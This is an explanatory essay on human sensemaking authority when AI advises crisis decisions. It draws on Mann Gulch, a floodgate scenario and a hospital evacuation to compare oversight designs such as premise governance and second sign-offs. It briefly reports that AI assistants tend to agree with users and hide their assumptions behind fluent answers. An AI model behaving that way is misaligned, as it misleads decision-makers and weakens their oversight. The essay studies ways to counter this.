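# Human authority to interpret AI advice in crisis decisions

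## What is sensemaking authority in a crisis?

Sensemaking authority is the recognised right to decide which interpretation of a situation will guide action. Somebody holds it in most emergencies, whether or not a rule assigns it. That person may be an incident commander, a chief executive or sometimes just the person whose account the others believe. Organisations now also use artificial intelligence (AI) in emergencies to forecast how a disruption will spread, allocate scarce resources and recommend what to do next. Someone has to interpret these outputs too, because a flood forecast or a ranked list of patients is useful only alongside facts about the place, the people and the day, and a person must judge whether it fits those facts.

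Decision authority is the right to choose or approve an action. A person can hold it even when someone else, or software, has already settled the interpretation.

### Threat, urgency and uncertainty

A crisis is a serious threat that people must deal with under time pressure and deep uncertainty. People have time to study a threat that isn't urgent and consult others about it. An urgent but familiar threat, such as an ordinary kitchen fire, calls for a well-practised drill. In a crisis, people may not know what sort of event they are facing, in addition to lacking data about it, so they cannot tell which drill applies.

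Under pressure, commanders fall back on rules of thumb, according to CREST's *Factors that affect command decision making*, guidance from a British centre for security research. These rules can work well for experienced people, but few commanders build up that experience because major incidents are rare and differ so much from one another. Some commanders fail to act in time, or at all, which CREST calls decision inertia. Crises can also last for weeks. An explosion at a mill in Bosley, in the north of England, tied up emergency services for more than 30 days.

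### What the crew believed at Mann Gulch

Sensemaking is working out what is going on in an unclear situation well enough to act, and revising that account as events unfold. The organisational psychologist Karl Weick did much to bring the idea into the study of organisations. His best-known case is the forest fire at Mann Gulch, Montana, on 5 August 1949, in which 13 men died. *The Collapse of Sensemaking in Organizations* (Weick, 1993) reanalyses their deaths using facts from Norman Maclean's book *Young Men and Fire*.

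Fifteen smokejumpers, firefighters who parachute into remote country, landed in the gulch that afternoon. Their radio broke when it hit the ground. They met a ranger, Jim Harrison, who had been fighting the fire alone for four hours, and ate supper. They expected a "10:00 fire", one that a crew can surround and isolate by ten o'clock the next morning. The spotters on the aircraft had expected the same.

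The fire soon stopped behaving as the crew had expected. The flames on the south side looked intense, and the crew grew uneasy. But the foreman, Wagner Dodge, had stopped to eat with Harrison, and one of the jumpers was taking photographs. In Weick's reading, the men took these as signs that the fire could not be serious, despite what they sensed themselves.

At about 5:40 p.m. Dodge rejoined the crew at the head of the line as it walked towards the river. He saw that the fire had crossed the gulch 200 yards ahead and was coming at them. He turned the men round and led them up a steep slope through tall grass. Nobody else had seen the fire cross, so the others thought he was leading them away from safety at the river. Nor was he heading straight for the top. Flames 30 feet high gained on them at 610 feet a minute. Dodge shouted to the men to drop their tools. Then he set light to the grass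 ahead of the crew and told everyone to lie on the burnt ground.

The order was right, because burnt grass gives an approaching fire nothing to burn. Dodge survived by lying in the ashes, but no one joined him. Two men, Sallee and Rumsey, escaped through a crevice in the ridge, and the other 13 died.

Weick gives several reasons why a correct order failed. To the men, the new fire seemed to be in the middle of their only way out. The crew's usual way of checking an order had also broken down. Normally the leader went first and assessed the situation, while the second in command, William Hellman, stayed at the rear, repeated the orders and made sure the men understood them. Earlier that afternoon, Dodge had sent Hellman ahead with the crew. The line stretched out, the man with the camera tried to lead, and nobody remained at the back to pass orders along. The command to drop tools made matters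 worse, in Weick's view, because the tools were what made these men a fire crew. Men who no longer felt like a crew had little reason to obey its foreman, and at least one thought Dodge had gone mad.

Dodge held decision authority by rank throughout, but the crew did not accept his account of the fire, and he had no time to explain it. The definition of sensemaking authority includes the word "recognised" because an interpretation guides a group only if the group accepts it.

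Weick argues more generally that organisations can be good at making decisions and still fail. Decision making needs reasonably clear questions, such as where to make a stand. The men at Mann Gulch did not yet have such a question because their labels no longer fit what they saw, and they needed new ones before they had anything to decide.

The evidence from this case may be weaker than Weick thought. By his count, Maclean's combination of interviews, documents, physical traces and fire modelling guarded against 12 of 15 recognised sources of error. But Maclean began collecting documents only in 1976, when Dodge had been dead for two decades, and he had only two surviving witnesses to interview. When he compared their memories with physical evidence at the site, they were less accurate for the minutes before the two men reached safety than for the time after, and Weick's argument depends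 on those earlier minutes. In 1951, a member of the official inquiry had also persuaded both survivors to change their testimony about the timing of key events.

Weick therefore largely inferred what the 13 men thought. By one account, Hellman said "To hell with that, I'm getting out of here", which could mean that he understood the order and refused it. The Forest Service's board of review concluded in 1949 that the men would have lived had they heeded Dodge. *Error and Blame, part 1* (2015), a blog essay on Weick's firefighting studies, points out that if his empirical analyses are wrong, much theory and practical advice loses its basis. Researchers still build on the case. After 19 firefighters died in Arizona in 2013, Parrish, Clark and Holloway (2020), in *The collapse of sensemaking at Yarnell Hill*, returned to Weick's account and focused on enactment, the actions by which people help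 create the situation they then have to interpret. Mann Gulch is best read as a clear illustration of how a correct instruction can fail, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

### Fitting data to a frame

Weick was interested in how a group loses its shared understanding. Gary Klein, a psychologist known for his studies of how fire commanders make decisions, developed the data/frame account with colleagues in the 2000s. It describes interpretation itself in more detail.

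A frame is the account of a situation that determines which facts count and which options people consider. It can be a story, a map, a diagnosis or a plan. In Klein's account, people form a first frame from a few striking facts, then use it to decide what to look for next and what to ignore as noise. If new facts fit, people add detail to the frame. If a fact does not fit, they may question the frame. They can then preserve it by explaining the fact away as a faulty gauge or an exception. They can also keep two frames in mind and look for facts that would distinguish them. Or they can replace the old frame with a new one, and facts they had dismissed may then become important.

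Explaining away an odd fact is often sensible, because most anomalies are trivial and a commander who abandoned her frame at each one would never act. Doing this repeatedly is dangerous, because people dismiss each contradiction separately and never consider them together. At Mann Gulch the frame was the 10:00 fire, and the foreman's supper and the photographs helped to preserve it. Only Dodge saw the fire crossing the gulch, the one observation that would have broken the frame outright.

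An AI output can enter this process as data or as a frame. A predicted river level is data, which a duty officer can weigh against a phone call from someone on the riverbank. A label such as "equipment failure" works as a frame, particularly if the same software also selects which readings to display. The officer may then never see a fact that would have made her question the label.

### Four powers inside the final say

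"The final say" covers at least four powers, and an organisation can give each to a different party. Setting the frame means settling on an account of the situation, which determines the relevant facts and the available options. Recommending means picking or ranking those options. Approving means letting an action go ahead, and overriding means rejecting or changing what the machine has recommended. Sensemaking authority is the power to set the frame, while decision authority covers approval and override.

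Suppose a storm hits a region, and software at the electricity company sorts thousands of incoming alarms. It labels the pattern as storm damage and ranks the repair jobs. The duty manager must approve the list before any crew can leave, and she can reorder or reject it. She approves it. But an intruder has been switching off substations under cover of the storm. Records of strange log-ins would have pointed to this, but she never saw them because log-ins have no bearing on storm damage. If she had rejected the list, the software would have offered another ranking of the same repairs. She could approve or override the list but had no control over how the software interpreted the alarms.

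A stubborn refusal to follow AI advice sometimes forces everyone to think again, but a person needs a reason to refuse, and that reason has to come from outside the AI's framing of the situation. For example, a technician at the substation might call to say that the equipment is undamaged. Without such a source, the right to override the advice is hard to use well.

A second reply is that no commander has ever set a frame alone. Engineers place the sensors, subordinates choose what to report and the organisation trains its staff, and all of this shapes an interpretation before the person in charge hears of it. This is true, so sensemaking authority cannot require the holder to build the whole picture from raw facts. A more workable requirement is that the holder can see what the frame leaves out, replace it and have others act on the new one.

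A hybrid decision architecture is an arrangement of people, AI systems and rules that sets who gathers information, interprets it, makes recommendations, decides and acts. *What to Automate, When, and Why?*, a conceptual model of crisis teams that include AI, treats the work as a loop of sensing, analysis, sharing and deciding, in which automation affects delay, reliability and trust. The frame may settle during sensing or analysis, so if an organisation puts its human check only at the deciding stage, the check may come after the frame has settled.

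Software can also gain influence over the frame without anyone intending to grant it. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, suggest, as a possibility to investigate, that machine outputs can acquire authority through delegation and organisational rules, even though the system has no human understanding of its role. For example, a rule that requires a manager to write a justification when she rejects the software's assessment, but not when she accepts it, would favour the software. Weick cites a similar, older claim by Brown (1978) that power works most strategically in the design of the frameworks that give "making decisions" its meaning.

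### Where the claim comes from

Lo Conte, Sancetta and Antonini (2025), in *Rethinking Business Continuity*, a crisis management study of ten Italian firms, write that effective collaboration with AI depends on "hybrid decision architectures in which humans retain ultimate sensemaking authority". They connect this authority with what they call critical interpretability, people's ability to question, put in context and override AI outputs in a crisis. They attribute the claim about authority to the management scholars Sebastian Raisch and Sebastian Krakowski.

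*Artificial Intelligence and Management* (Raisch and Krakowski, 2021) addresses a different problem. It starts from three popular business books that distinguish automation, in which a machine takes over a task, from augmentation, in which people and machines work on it closely together. The books advise firms to prefer augmentation. Raisch and Krakowski argue that the two cannot be separated in management, and that a firm that favours either one will harm itself.

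They also argue that augmentation can lead to automation over time, and that automation can later require people to step in again. At JP Morgan Chase, recruitment managers spent a year working with an AI tool to find reliable predictors of candidates' performance and remove biased ones. The bank then automated the assessment of candidates. But if it comes to need different skills, such as data science, a model built on past employees will work less well, and people will have to revise it.

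Automating one task can change the tasks around it. Symrise, a fragrance company, had its master perfumers correct an AI system for two years and then automated the generation of new formulas. As a result, the perfumers worked more closely with the system before and after that step. They had to enter the customer's objectives and constraints beforehand, then choose among the formulas and refine them, sometimes over hundreds of rounds.

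Raisch and Krakowski describe the risks of relying too heavily on either automation or augmentation. Too much automation leaves a firm without the human skill it would need to change course. Too much augmentation ties up resources in slow, error-prone joint work, and after a failure managers may invest still more to justify what they have already spent. They argue that firms should keep the two distinct and move deliberately between them, so that managers test machine output and human judgement against each other.

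They come closest here to the claim that Lo Conte and colleagues attribute to them. They write that moving between the two modes requires people to "retain overall responsibility for a managerial process". They cite earlier experiments in which people with that responsibility checked more and considered more information, which helps against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. They also give four reasons why managers stay involved. Machines have no purposes of their own, so managers must set the objectives. On complex problems, machines can offer only options that leave out some real constraints, so managers must make the final choice. Machines lack human senses and social skills. Machines also cannot carry what they learn from one task to another, though this was truer of the single-purpose systems of the time than of today's general-purpose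 models.

Lo Conte and colleagues' attribution is inaccurate as worded. Neither "sensemaking authority" nor "hybrid decision architecture" appears in the body of the 2021 article. The article is also not about crises. Its examples come from recruitment, perfumery and banking, and its most relevant remark on crises is that full automation is especially unlikely where ambiguity, complexity and rare events prevail.

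The duty manager at the electricity company had overall responsibility and the final choice among options, but neither gave her control over how the situation was framed. Setting objectives comes closer to giving that control, because an objective shapes what counts as relevant. But a perfumer knows what the customer wants before the machine starts, whereas in a crisis the objective depends on what is happening, which perhaps nobody knows yet.

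Part of the article even points the other way. Raisch and Krakowski describe "hybrid organizational systems" in which people and machines shape each other so closely that it may be impossible to tell their contributions apart. They write that no single actor in such a system has full control over the outcomes. If that is right, a manager may believe that she has kept the last word on what a situation means when the machine has been shaping her view of it for months. The article supports human responsibility, but Lo Conte and colleagues make the stronger claim about interpretation and have to defend it with their own evidence.

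They write next that crisis decisions involve ethical trade-offs, strategic ambiguity and reputational stakes that automated reasoning alone cannot resolve, citing "Power et al., 2021". They list this source as "Decision-making under pressure: Human-AI teaming in crisis response", by Power, Makel and Kazda, in the *International Journal of Crisis Communication*, published by CrisisComm Publications. Searches for the title, authors, journal and publisher turned up no such article. A different publisher, Lifescience Global, lists a journal of that name but leaves the space for its serial number blank. The article may still exist beyond the reach of searches, but readers cannot check it for now, so the case against automating ethical and reputational choices has to rest on other work.

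## How can a decision system leave the interpretation to people?

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, often split a task into stages before asking which to automate. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) uses four stages: gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree, from not at all to fully. A flood-control system might collect river levels automatically, leave a hydrologist to interpret them and have a crew open a gate by hand.

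A rule that a person must make the decision covers only the last two stages. The engineers' choice of sensors and the software's analysis of the readings may already have set the frame in the first two, as with the storm alarms at the electricity company.

In real work, these stages don't follow a strict order, because a frame also guides what data people gather next. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with Kaber that models of this kind may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. Designers can still use the stages to check which person or system does each part of the work.

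### One floodgate, four designs

Suppose a river runs past a town, and a gate upstream can divert water onto low farmland with a campsite on it. At 1 a.m. on a wet night, software uses river gauge readings to forecast that water will top the town's embankment at 4 a.m. To prevent this, somebody must open the gate by 2 a.m. The duty engineer doesn't know that a fallen tree has jammed under a bridge just downstream of the main gauge. Water is backing up behind the tree, so the gauge reads high although the town is in no danger. A farmer who lives beside the bridge can see the tree.

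The software has no feed from the bridge. A second gauge, further upstream, shows a normal level, but the forecast gives it little weight. The software can only calculate options for the gate, so sending a crew to clear the tree is not among them.

In the most cautious design, the AI only summarises the evidence. The engineer reads that the main gauge is high and rising and that the forecast shows water over the embankment at 4 a.m. She has to think of a response herself. The system takes no action on its own, so she has a full hour to telephone people, and any of them can object. But the software has already gathered and analysed the evidence, and its summary already presents the situation as a flood.

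Summaries can sway people even when they contain no advice. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) asked 278 people in the United States to judge four products, including a camera and a dog leash, that they might buy for a friend. Everyone saw the product page first. Half then saw an AI summary of customer reviews followed by some actual reviews, and the other half saw the reviews before the summary. The researchers edited the summaries by hand so that the positive and negative versions covered the same features.

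The researchers estimated that a summary moved people's attitudes towards its own verdict by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale when they saw it before the reviews, and by about 0.4 points when they saw it afterwards. The reviews had much the same influence in either order. Participants rated the reviews as more helpful, even though the summaries sometimes moved them more, so they may not have noticed how much the summaries influenced them. Nobody in this experiment faced a deadline or had any special training, and the size of the effect may be quite different in a control room. The results still give reason to doubt that a summary leaves the engineer's interpretation unaffected.

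Now suppose the AI also recommends opening the gate and waits for approval. The engineer still has an hour, and the gate stays shut if she refuses or does nothing. But her question is now narrower because she is judging a proposal about the gate, and anyone she calls will probably hear a question about the gate too. The benefit of a recommendation may outweigh this drawback. In a trauma-care experiment, *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that people made better decisions with both AI information and a recommendation than with no AI.

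Under a veto design, silence lets an action go ahead instead of stopping it. At 1 a.m. the software displays a notice that the gate will open in 15 minutes unless the engineer cancels. If she is busy with a call about a landslide, the gate opens. The farmer can object only through her, and only if they speak before 1.15. The organisation chose the 15-minute limit when it set up the system, without knowing how long it would take to check a bridge in the dark. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the American aviation regulator's design standard, warns that people cannot stay aware of a system's state passively and need to be actively involved to respond to emergencies. An engineer who only watches for actions to veto may be slow to notice one she should stop.

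The AI can also act first and report afterwards. In that case, the gate opens at 1 a.m. and the engineer learns of it a minute later. She can close it again, but by then water is heading for the campsite. Nobody interprets the situation that night before the gate opens. People did their interpreting months earlier, when they chose the gauges and wrote the rule for opening the gate, and only an objection made then could have prevented the opening. This design may still be right when there is no time to consult anyone, if the people who write the rule have thought hard about how the readings could mislead.

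The software gives the same account of the night in all four designs. The designs differ in who must act to keep the gate shut and how long people have to object. Sheridan and William Verplank had earlier ranked such arrangements on a ten-level scale, with each step up shifting control from the person to the machine. An organisation could move down that scale from reporting to approval and gain an hour for objections, but its engineer would still see the same mistaken flood forecast.

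*Rethinking How Humans and Machines Make Sense Together* (Gagnon and de Regt, 2020) proposes four types of human–machine interaction, based on how complex the context is and how severe the consequences of a wrong decision would be. This could help an organisation match the design to the task in advance. A crisis makes that harder, because people may misjudge the complexity at the start. At 1 a.m. the engineer would probably think she had a simple problem, a high river, and would see her mistake only after learning about the tree.

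### Judging before the forecast appears

An organisation can help the engineer form her own interpretation by asking for it before she sees the AI's output. She would see the raw gauge levels, write down what she thinks is happening and how sure she is, and only then look at the forecast. She might notice that the level upstream is normal and write "blockage?". If the forecast then conflicted with her note, she would have her own reason to investigate.

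Researchers have tested this device, which is one of a family called cognitive forcing functions. These interrupt quick judgement and make a person think analytically. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces them to medicine and aviation, where they include checklists and "diagnostic time-outs". Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found that such functions reduced overreliance on AI significantly more than explaining the AI's recommendations did. But there was a trade-off between how well people performed with a system and how much they trusted and liked it. People who enjoy effortful thinking also benefited more than others, so a control room can't count on the functions to help everyone.

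Less reliance on AI is not always an improvement. In their review of earlier research, Mastrianni and colleagues report that delaying a recommendation, or asking for a provisional decision first, can make people less likely to accept AI advice, right or wrong. If the flood were real, an engineer who had already written "blockage?" might hold on to that idea for too long.

Haste seems to make this worse. Mastrianni and colleagues describe an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues in which people saw AI predictions at the start of a task. Participants were more likely to move far enough away from wrong predictions when they had more time. Cao and colleagues showed people AI recommendations after they had made a first decision, and more time made them more willing to change their minds and accept the advice. In both cases, people in a hurry tended to stay with whatever judgement came first. A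 recorded judgement may therefore protect the engineer's frame most when she is rushed, even if that frame is wrong.

Asking people to decide before they see the recommendation can also slow them down. Swaroop and colleagues found that, under time pressure, people answered faster when they saw the recommendation before deciding, with similar accuracy. None of these three experiments used experts, and the tasks included estimating counts and predicting students' performance, so trained emergency staff might behave differently.

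Recording people's confidence along with their judgement may help. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) includes an analysis of 206 trials in which 27 people first gave an answer that differed from the AI's. More confident people were less likely to switch to the AI's answer, with an odds ratio of 0.58 after adjustment for whether the person and the AI were right. The sample was small, and the researchers ran this analysis only after the study. If the pattern holds, people are likely to drop a hesitant note such as "blockage?" in favour of a confident forecast, even when the note is correct.

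In a control room with several people, an early AI output could affect all of them at once. Cheng and Houben (2026) warn in *Who's Sense is This?* that an AI insight can direct a group's view while its members' own ideas are still vague. They start from the finding that when people work together and one shares an insight too early, the others may concentrate on it without properly checking its quality. They argue that the early insight will usually come from AI, because it can turn scattered notes into a clear account in seconds. In their example, an AI links incomplete clues in a criminal case by making assumptions. Investigators then see a diagram with a confidently worded explanation, which affects how they connect the evidence. They may lose their own perspectives before the group has begun to discuss the case.

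Cheng and Houben suggest, but have not tested, that people may adopt AI insights because they sometimes prefer algorithmic judgements to human ones, because good early results encourage reliance, and because AI presents its conclusions persuasively. The preference for algorithms may be weaker in a crisis. Cheng and Houben also infer from earlier studies that people tend to avoid algorithms when a poor decision could have serious consequences. The product experiment by Wang and colleagues gives the warning some support, because the AI summary had more influence when it came first, but it tested individuals, not groups. A cautious team could have each member write down an account of the situation before anyone opens the AI's. This would take a few minutes, which a team with an hour can probably spare.

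### Sources, explanations and rival accounts

A person who has already seen the forecast needs some way to see what it is based on. A common approach is to provide explanations, which might show which readings contributed most to a prediction. Kaur, Adar and colleagues (2022) argue in *Sensible AI* that such explanations will always fall short, because designers improve the explanation and neglect the person who has to understand it. They base their argument on Weick's properties of sensemaking, which include people's tendencies to treat a few cues as the whole picture and to settle for a plausible account without searching for an accurate one.

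Kaur and colleagues imagine a radiologist who uses AI to look for COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Earlier research had found that such a model sometimes relied on markers that varied with how the image was taken. A map of the areas that influenced the prediction would highlight these markers as well as parts of the lungs. The radiologist could spot the fault, but might instead focus on the lungs and explain the markers away, perhaps by supposing that the patient had moved. In Klein's terms, the radiologist would be preserving the frame. Similarly, an explanation that the engineer's forecast depends mainly on a high reading at the main gauge would be accurate and plausible but would not reveal the tree.

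Kaur and colleagues propose remedies that require more work from the reader. A system could prompt people to think of possible explanations before it shows one. It could show cases with similar inputs and different outcomes, or list the inputs that mattered least to the prediction as well as those that mattered most. On the night of the flood warning, such a list might include the upstream gauge with its ordinary level. The principles come from organisations that run dangerous operations with few catastrophes, such as air traffic control and nuclear power stations, where people watch for small failures and resist simple labels. Kaur and colleagues did not test their design ideas for AI.

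Designers can also show the underlying sources and the age of each reading. The product experiment gives some support for showing sources, because only the actual reviews could displace a first impression. When the summary and the reviews disagreed, the odds that people would change their rating after reading the reviews were about 2.6 times as high as when the two agreed. For the engineer, the equivalent would be to put the raw levels from every gauge on the same screen as the forecast. People may not look for them elsewhere. Wang and colleagues cite research in which people who saw AI summaries were less likely to click on links. The experiment did not test showing the age of data, but the reason to show it is that an hour-old river level can look current.

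The system can also be required to show a rival hypothesis. The engineer would see "heavy flow from upstream" beside "blockage below the main gauge", with an observation that could distinguish them. A gauge below the bridge should also be high if the flow is heavy, but low if the river is blocked, in which case the sensible response is to send a crew to the bridge. Medicine already has a version of this, in which a doctor must state an alternative before accepting a diagnosis.

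The evidence for AI systems that support rival hypotheses is thinner. Mastrianni and colleagues describe a study in which some intensive care and emergency doctors preferred an AI that brought information together to help them form and test hypotheses over one that gave risk scores. The study did not measure whether such an AI led to better decisions. The hypotheses also have to be substantially different. If the same software writes both from the same gauges, the engineer may get two that differ only in how large the flood will be. It would be safer to have a person supply at least one of them.

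### Premise governance

In *From Sycophancy to Sensemaking*, Jain, Khurana and colleagues (2026) argue that software should block an important action until people have settled the assumptions behind it. They call this premise governance. They worry that AI assistants tend to agree with their users and give fluent answers that hide their underlying assumptions. They argue that this matters most when people disagree about goals, learn late whether a decision was good and cannot easily reverse it.

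In their proposal, a premise is an explicit claim that helps justify an action. It is "load-bearing" if its truth determines what to do. Every premise has one of four statuses: draft, contested, committed or rejected. It is also linked to the evidence for it and to the actions that depend on it. A premise becomes committed only when the evidence meets the expert's threshold and the premise violates no constraint already committed.

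The system allows an action only when every load-bearing premise behind it is committed, or when the expert explicitly overrides the block and the system logs the risk. A language model can propose changes to the premises, but a separate layer of software keeps the record, checks each change and enforces this blocking rule. Jain and colleagues separate the two because a language model can produce a detailed justification on demand without giving people a record they can audit and edit.

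When a new observation or an expert's objection conflicts with a premise, the system classifies the conflict by the kind of premise involved. Each kind has its own response:

| Kind of premise | What it covers | Response to a conflict | Floodgate example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleological | Goals, limits and priorities | Reframe: revise the goals or priorities | "Protecting the town justifies flooding the fields" |
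| Epistemic | Beliefs about causes and what will happen | Investigate: look for evidence that would settle the matter | "A high main gauge means a heavy flow" |
| Procedural | Standards of evidence, roles and rules for deciding | Negotiate: agree on a better rule | "One gauge is enough evidence to open the gate" |

Jain and colleagues illustrate the idea with a physics teacher who asks an AI assistant for practice questions on Newton's third law. She wants her student to get at least 80 per cent of routine questions right. When he reaches 85 per cent, she prepares to move on. In class, however, he can't explain why the forces are equal and opposite, or apply the law to swimming. The faulty premise is that high scores show understanding. Under premise governance, the assistant would mark this premise as contested and suggest a short test in which the student teaches the law back and solves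 a new kind of problem. The teacher would then decide whether to move on.

At the floodgate, the premise "a high main gauge means a heavy flow" might begin as a draft. When the farmer rings at 1.10 to report the tree, the premise becomes contested. The engineer then sees a small extract from the full record, which Jain and colleagues call a decision slice. It contains the disputed premise, the farmer's report and its source, what would change if the premise were false, and one or two ways forward, such as checking a gauge below the bridge or opening the gate slightly and logging the risk. The gate stays shut until she settles the premise or overrides the block.

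The system should not raise every doubt in this way, since each question takes up the engineer's time. Jain and colleagues want it to prioritise doubts that could change the recommended action and checks that are worth the time they take. A 10-centimetre error in the main gauge may not matter if the recommendation would be the same without it.

This proposal deals more directly with the frame than the other devices, because it gives people a list of assumptions they can dispute. But someone has to put the right assumption on the list. The engineer's system might include a premise about rainfall but none about the river being clear below the gauge. Jain and colleagues partly address this problem by having the system record any report that doesn't clearly match an existing premise as unlinked, which leaves people to resolve it in discussion. The system would therefore keep the farmer's report,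 provided that he rings and someone enters what he says. If he doesn't ring, the engineer could still flood the campsite after approving every premise on the list.

The blocking rule also favours waiting, because it puts extra work on anyone who wants to act before the premises are settled. That is sensible when there is time and a mistake is hard to undo. But in a flood, delay can do as much harm as a wrong action, and the engineer would need to override the block quickly. Her organisation would also have to treat logged overrides as a normal part of the job, because staff who expect blame for each one may wait too long.

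Jain and colleagues wrote a position paper and have not tested the design. They predict that it would let teams reach decisions sooner, with equally good outcomes, because they would no longer reopen settled questions. They also predict that people would less often wrongly accept or wrongly override AI advice. An experiment could check both predictions, and a crisis exercise would be a harder test than tutoring because the premises would change while people were still arguing about them.

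### Escalation and a second signature

An escalation trigger is a condition under which a system passes a decision to someone else. The floodgate system might call a regional manager whenever two gauges disagree sharply or there are people on the farmland. Jain and colleagues propose escalating high-stakes conflicts that need an expert's ruling, but they leave open how a system should learn from experts when to escalate.

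A trigger that depends on the forecast's own uncertainty may never fire if the model is confident and wrong, as it could be with the tree under the bridge. Disagreement between gauges is a better trigger, as is a call from anyone on the spot who disputes the forecast. The most senior person isn't always the right one to receive the decision. Kaur and colleagues point out that reliable organisations defer to the people who know most about the situation, who are often junior. Here, the regional manager may know less about the river than the engineer, and both know less about the bridge than the farmer.

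A second sign-off, which also comes up in Lo Conte and colleagues' study of Italian firms, requires another person to agree before the action goes ahead. Kaur and colleagues propose a similar check for hospitals, in which every member of a patient's care team would review an AI diagnosis individually before the team discusses it. They also suggest that several people look at the same output in different contexts to improve the team's chance of finding a fault, but they tested neither proposal.

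A second signature adds little if both people read the same summary. The second person would confirm that opening the gate is a sensible response to a flood, and neither would ask whether there is a flood. To be independent, the second signatory needs different material, such as the raw gauge levels without the forecast, and should describe the situation in writing before hearing the engineer's account. A call to someone near the bridge would be better still. This might take half an hour, which is possible if the gate waits for approval, but with a 15-minute veto the gate would open before the second person had finished.

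## Why are ethical and reputational choices hard to automate?

Suppose there is no tree under the bridge, and the river really is about to flood the town. The duty engineer understands the situation correctly, but opening the gate will still send water over a campsite. She cannot learn from any gauge how much danger she may impose on the campers to protect the town.

People who oppose automating ethical and reputational choices rely on four arguments, often without separating them. First, people may disagree about the goal, so there is no agreed quantity to optimise. Second, some values may have no common scale. Third, a new kind of crisis may lie outside the data from which a system learned. Fourth, those who bear the consequences may have a right to a decision from someone who can answer for it. SAPEA's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* (2025), a review by European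 science academies for the European Commission, includes versions of all four and advises against referring morally difficult decisions to an AI tool. Better software could weaken some of these arguments but not others.

### A hospital in the path of a flood

A hospital has a 20% chance of flooding tonight. If it floods with the patients inside, 15 of them will die, so staying means 0.2 × 15 = 3 expected deaths. Moving everyone would kill 2 patients whether or not the flood comes, because some are too ill for the journey. A system that minimises expected deaths will recommend moving.

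The hospital manager may think it worse to kill a patient by moving him than to lose a patient to a flood. Many people distinguish between causing harm and failing to prevent it. If deaths caused by the move count double, moving scores 2 × 2 = 4 against 3 for staying, and the recommendation changes to staying. For any weight *w*, moving scores 2*w*, which exceeds 3 when *w* is above 1.5.

Software can do this arithmetic instantly, and it helps the manager to know that her decision depends on whether her weight is above or below 1.5. But she can't work out which weight to use from flood data, because people who agree on every forecast can still choose different weights, such as 1 and 2. A language model could propose a weight and defend it eloquently, but it would have to rely on moral reasons that other people might reject. Its skill at forecasting floods would give them no reason to accept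 its view.

A better forecast can still make the disagreement matter less:

| Chance of flooding | Staying | Moving, weight 1 | Moving, weight 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 | 2 | 4 | Both weights favour staying |
| 20% | 3 | 2 | 4 | The weights disagree |
| 30% | 4.5 | 2 | 4 | Both weights favour moving |

The two weights lead to different decisions only when the chance of flooding is between about 13% and 27%. If new readings move the forecast outside that range, the manager and her critics can agree on what to do even if they still disagree about the weights. Better information alone can therefore settle some choices that seem to depend on ethics.

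### Disagreement about the goal

People could also disagree about what the hospital should count. Suppose the two patients who would die in the move could otherwise expect 30 more years each, while the 15 at risk from the flood could expect ten. Staying then loses 0.2 × 150 = 30 expected years of life and moving loses 60, so a system that counts years recommends staying, even if it gives no extra weight to deaths caused by the move. But staying also carries a 20% chance of 15 deaths in one night, against an 80% chance that nobody dies. A manager who cares most about avoiding a catastrophe might accept two deaths to eliminate the risk of 15.

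Part of this argument is about what AI can do. SAPEA holds that AI cannot adequately represent many of the values involved because they are abstract and hard to formalise. This objection is stronger against systems that need a numerical objective than against language models, which accept instructions in ordinary words. A future system might also interview patients and staff and accurately estimate what each would choose.

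Even a perfect survey would not end the disagreement. If 60% of the patients want to leave and 40% want to stay, somebody has to decide whether the majority may bind the rest, and whether the patients most likely to die on the journey should have a veto. The SAPEA review adds that AI cannot take part in democratic deliberation to negotiate such conflicts. Software could summarise everyone's position, perhaps better than a tired manager could, but it has no recognised right to settle the matter for other people, and making it more capable would not give it that right.

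### Values without a common scale

Even one person with settled values may be unable to combine them all into a single number. For example, a patient on the third floor may have only hours to live and have her family with her. Moving her would slightly lower her risk of drowning but separate her from them. The manager may find that neither option is better.

The two options may be exactly equal. They may instead be what the philosopher Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), called incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equal either. A small improvement to one option can help to tell these cases apart. Suppose the hospital finds a slightly more comfortable ambulance. If the options were equal before, moving should now be the better choice. If the manager still cannot rank them, they were probably not equal, and no single score could represent how she values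 them.

She may also have a ranking and not yet know it, in which case more time, or a system that asks good questions, might bring it out. Hospitals trade safety against comfort and money whenever they set a budget, so a sceptic could say they already have an exchange rate in practice. But a budget records what a hospital chose under particular pressures, and two departments in the same building may imply quite different prices for the same benefit.

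If the argument succeeds, it applies to people too, since the manager has no common scale for comparing the options either. Software can still discard any option that is worse than another in every respect and show the manager the rest side by side, without weighting the criteria. Calculation can't choose among the remaining options, but it doesn't follow that a person must. Giving the choice to a person needs a separate justification, such as the claim that someone must answer for it.

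### Crises unlike the past

SAPEA warns that climate change and conflict may produce situations for which no training data exist. Many models of extreme weather are built on the assumption that future events will resemble past ones. This casts doubt on the hospital's 20% chance of flooding, but not on the weight given to the harm. If building work has weakened the embankment since the model's last update, the true chance might be 40%.

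This is a claim about ability, so people can test it by measuring how well current systems judge unfamiliar crises, and better systems could weaken it. The SAPEA review takes from Weick the idea of flexibility to reframe a problem when a first approach fails, and says that AI still lacks it. But the review mentions progress in applying what models have learned to new kinds of extreme weather.

CREST pointed out that few commanders build up experience of major incidents, so people don't set a very high standard here either. Novelty gives an organisation good reason to distrust a particular system until the organisation has tested it. But novelty can't justify permanently reserving ethical choices for people, because the same argument would apply equally to a forecast of river levels.

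### Someone who can answer

To answer for a decision, a person has to explain why she made it, listen to objections and accept the consequences if she was wrong. A family whose father died in the ambulance could reasonably demand this of the hospital. SAPEA doubts that AI has a mandate to make, or even support, decisions with such an impact. At a panel reported in Khaleej Times' *'People make the call'* (2026), Oleksandr Balanutsa, Ukraine's ambassador to the United Arab Emirates and a former deputy defence minister, said that if a system recommends a wrong decision, responsibility lies with "the person who presses the button".

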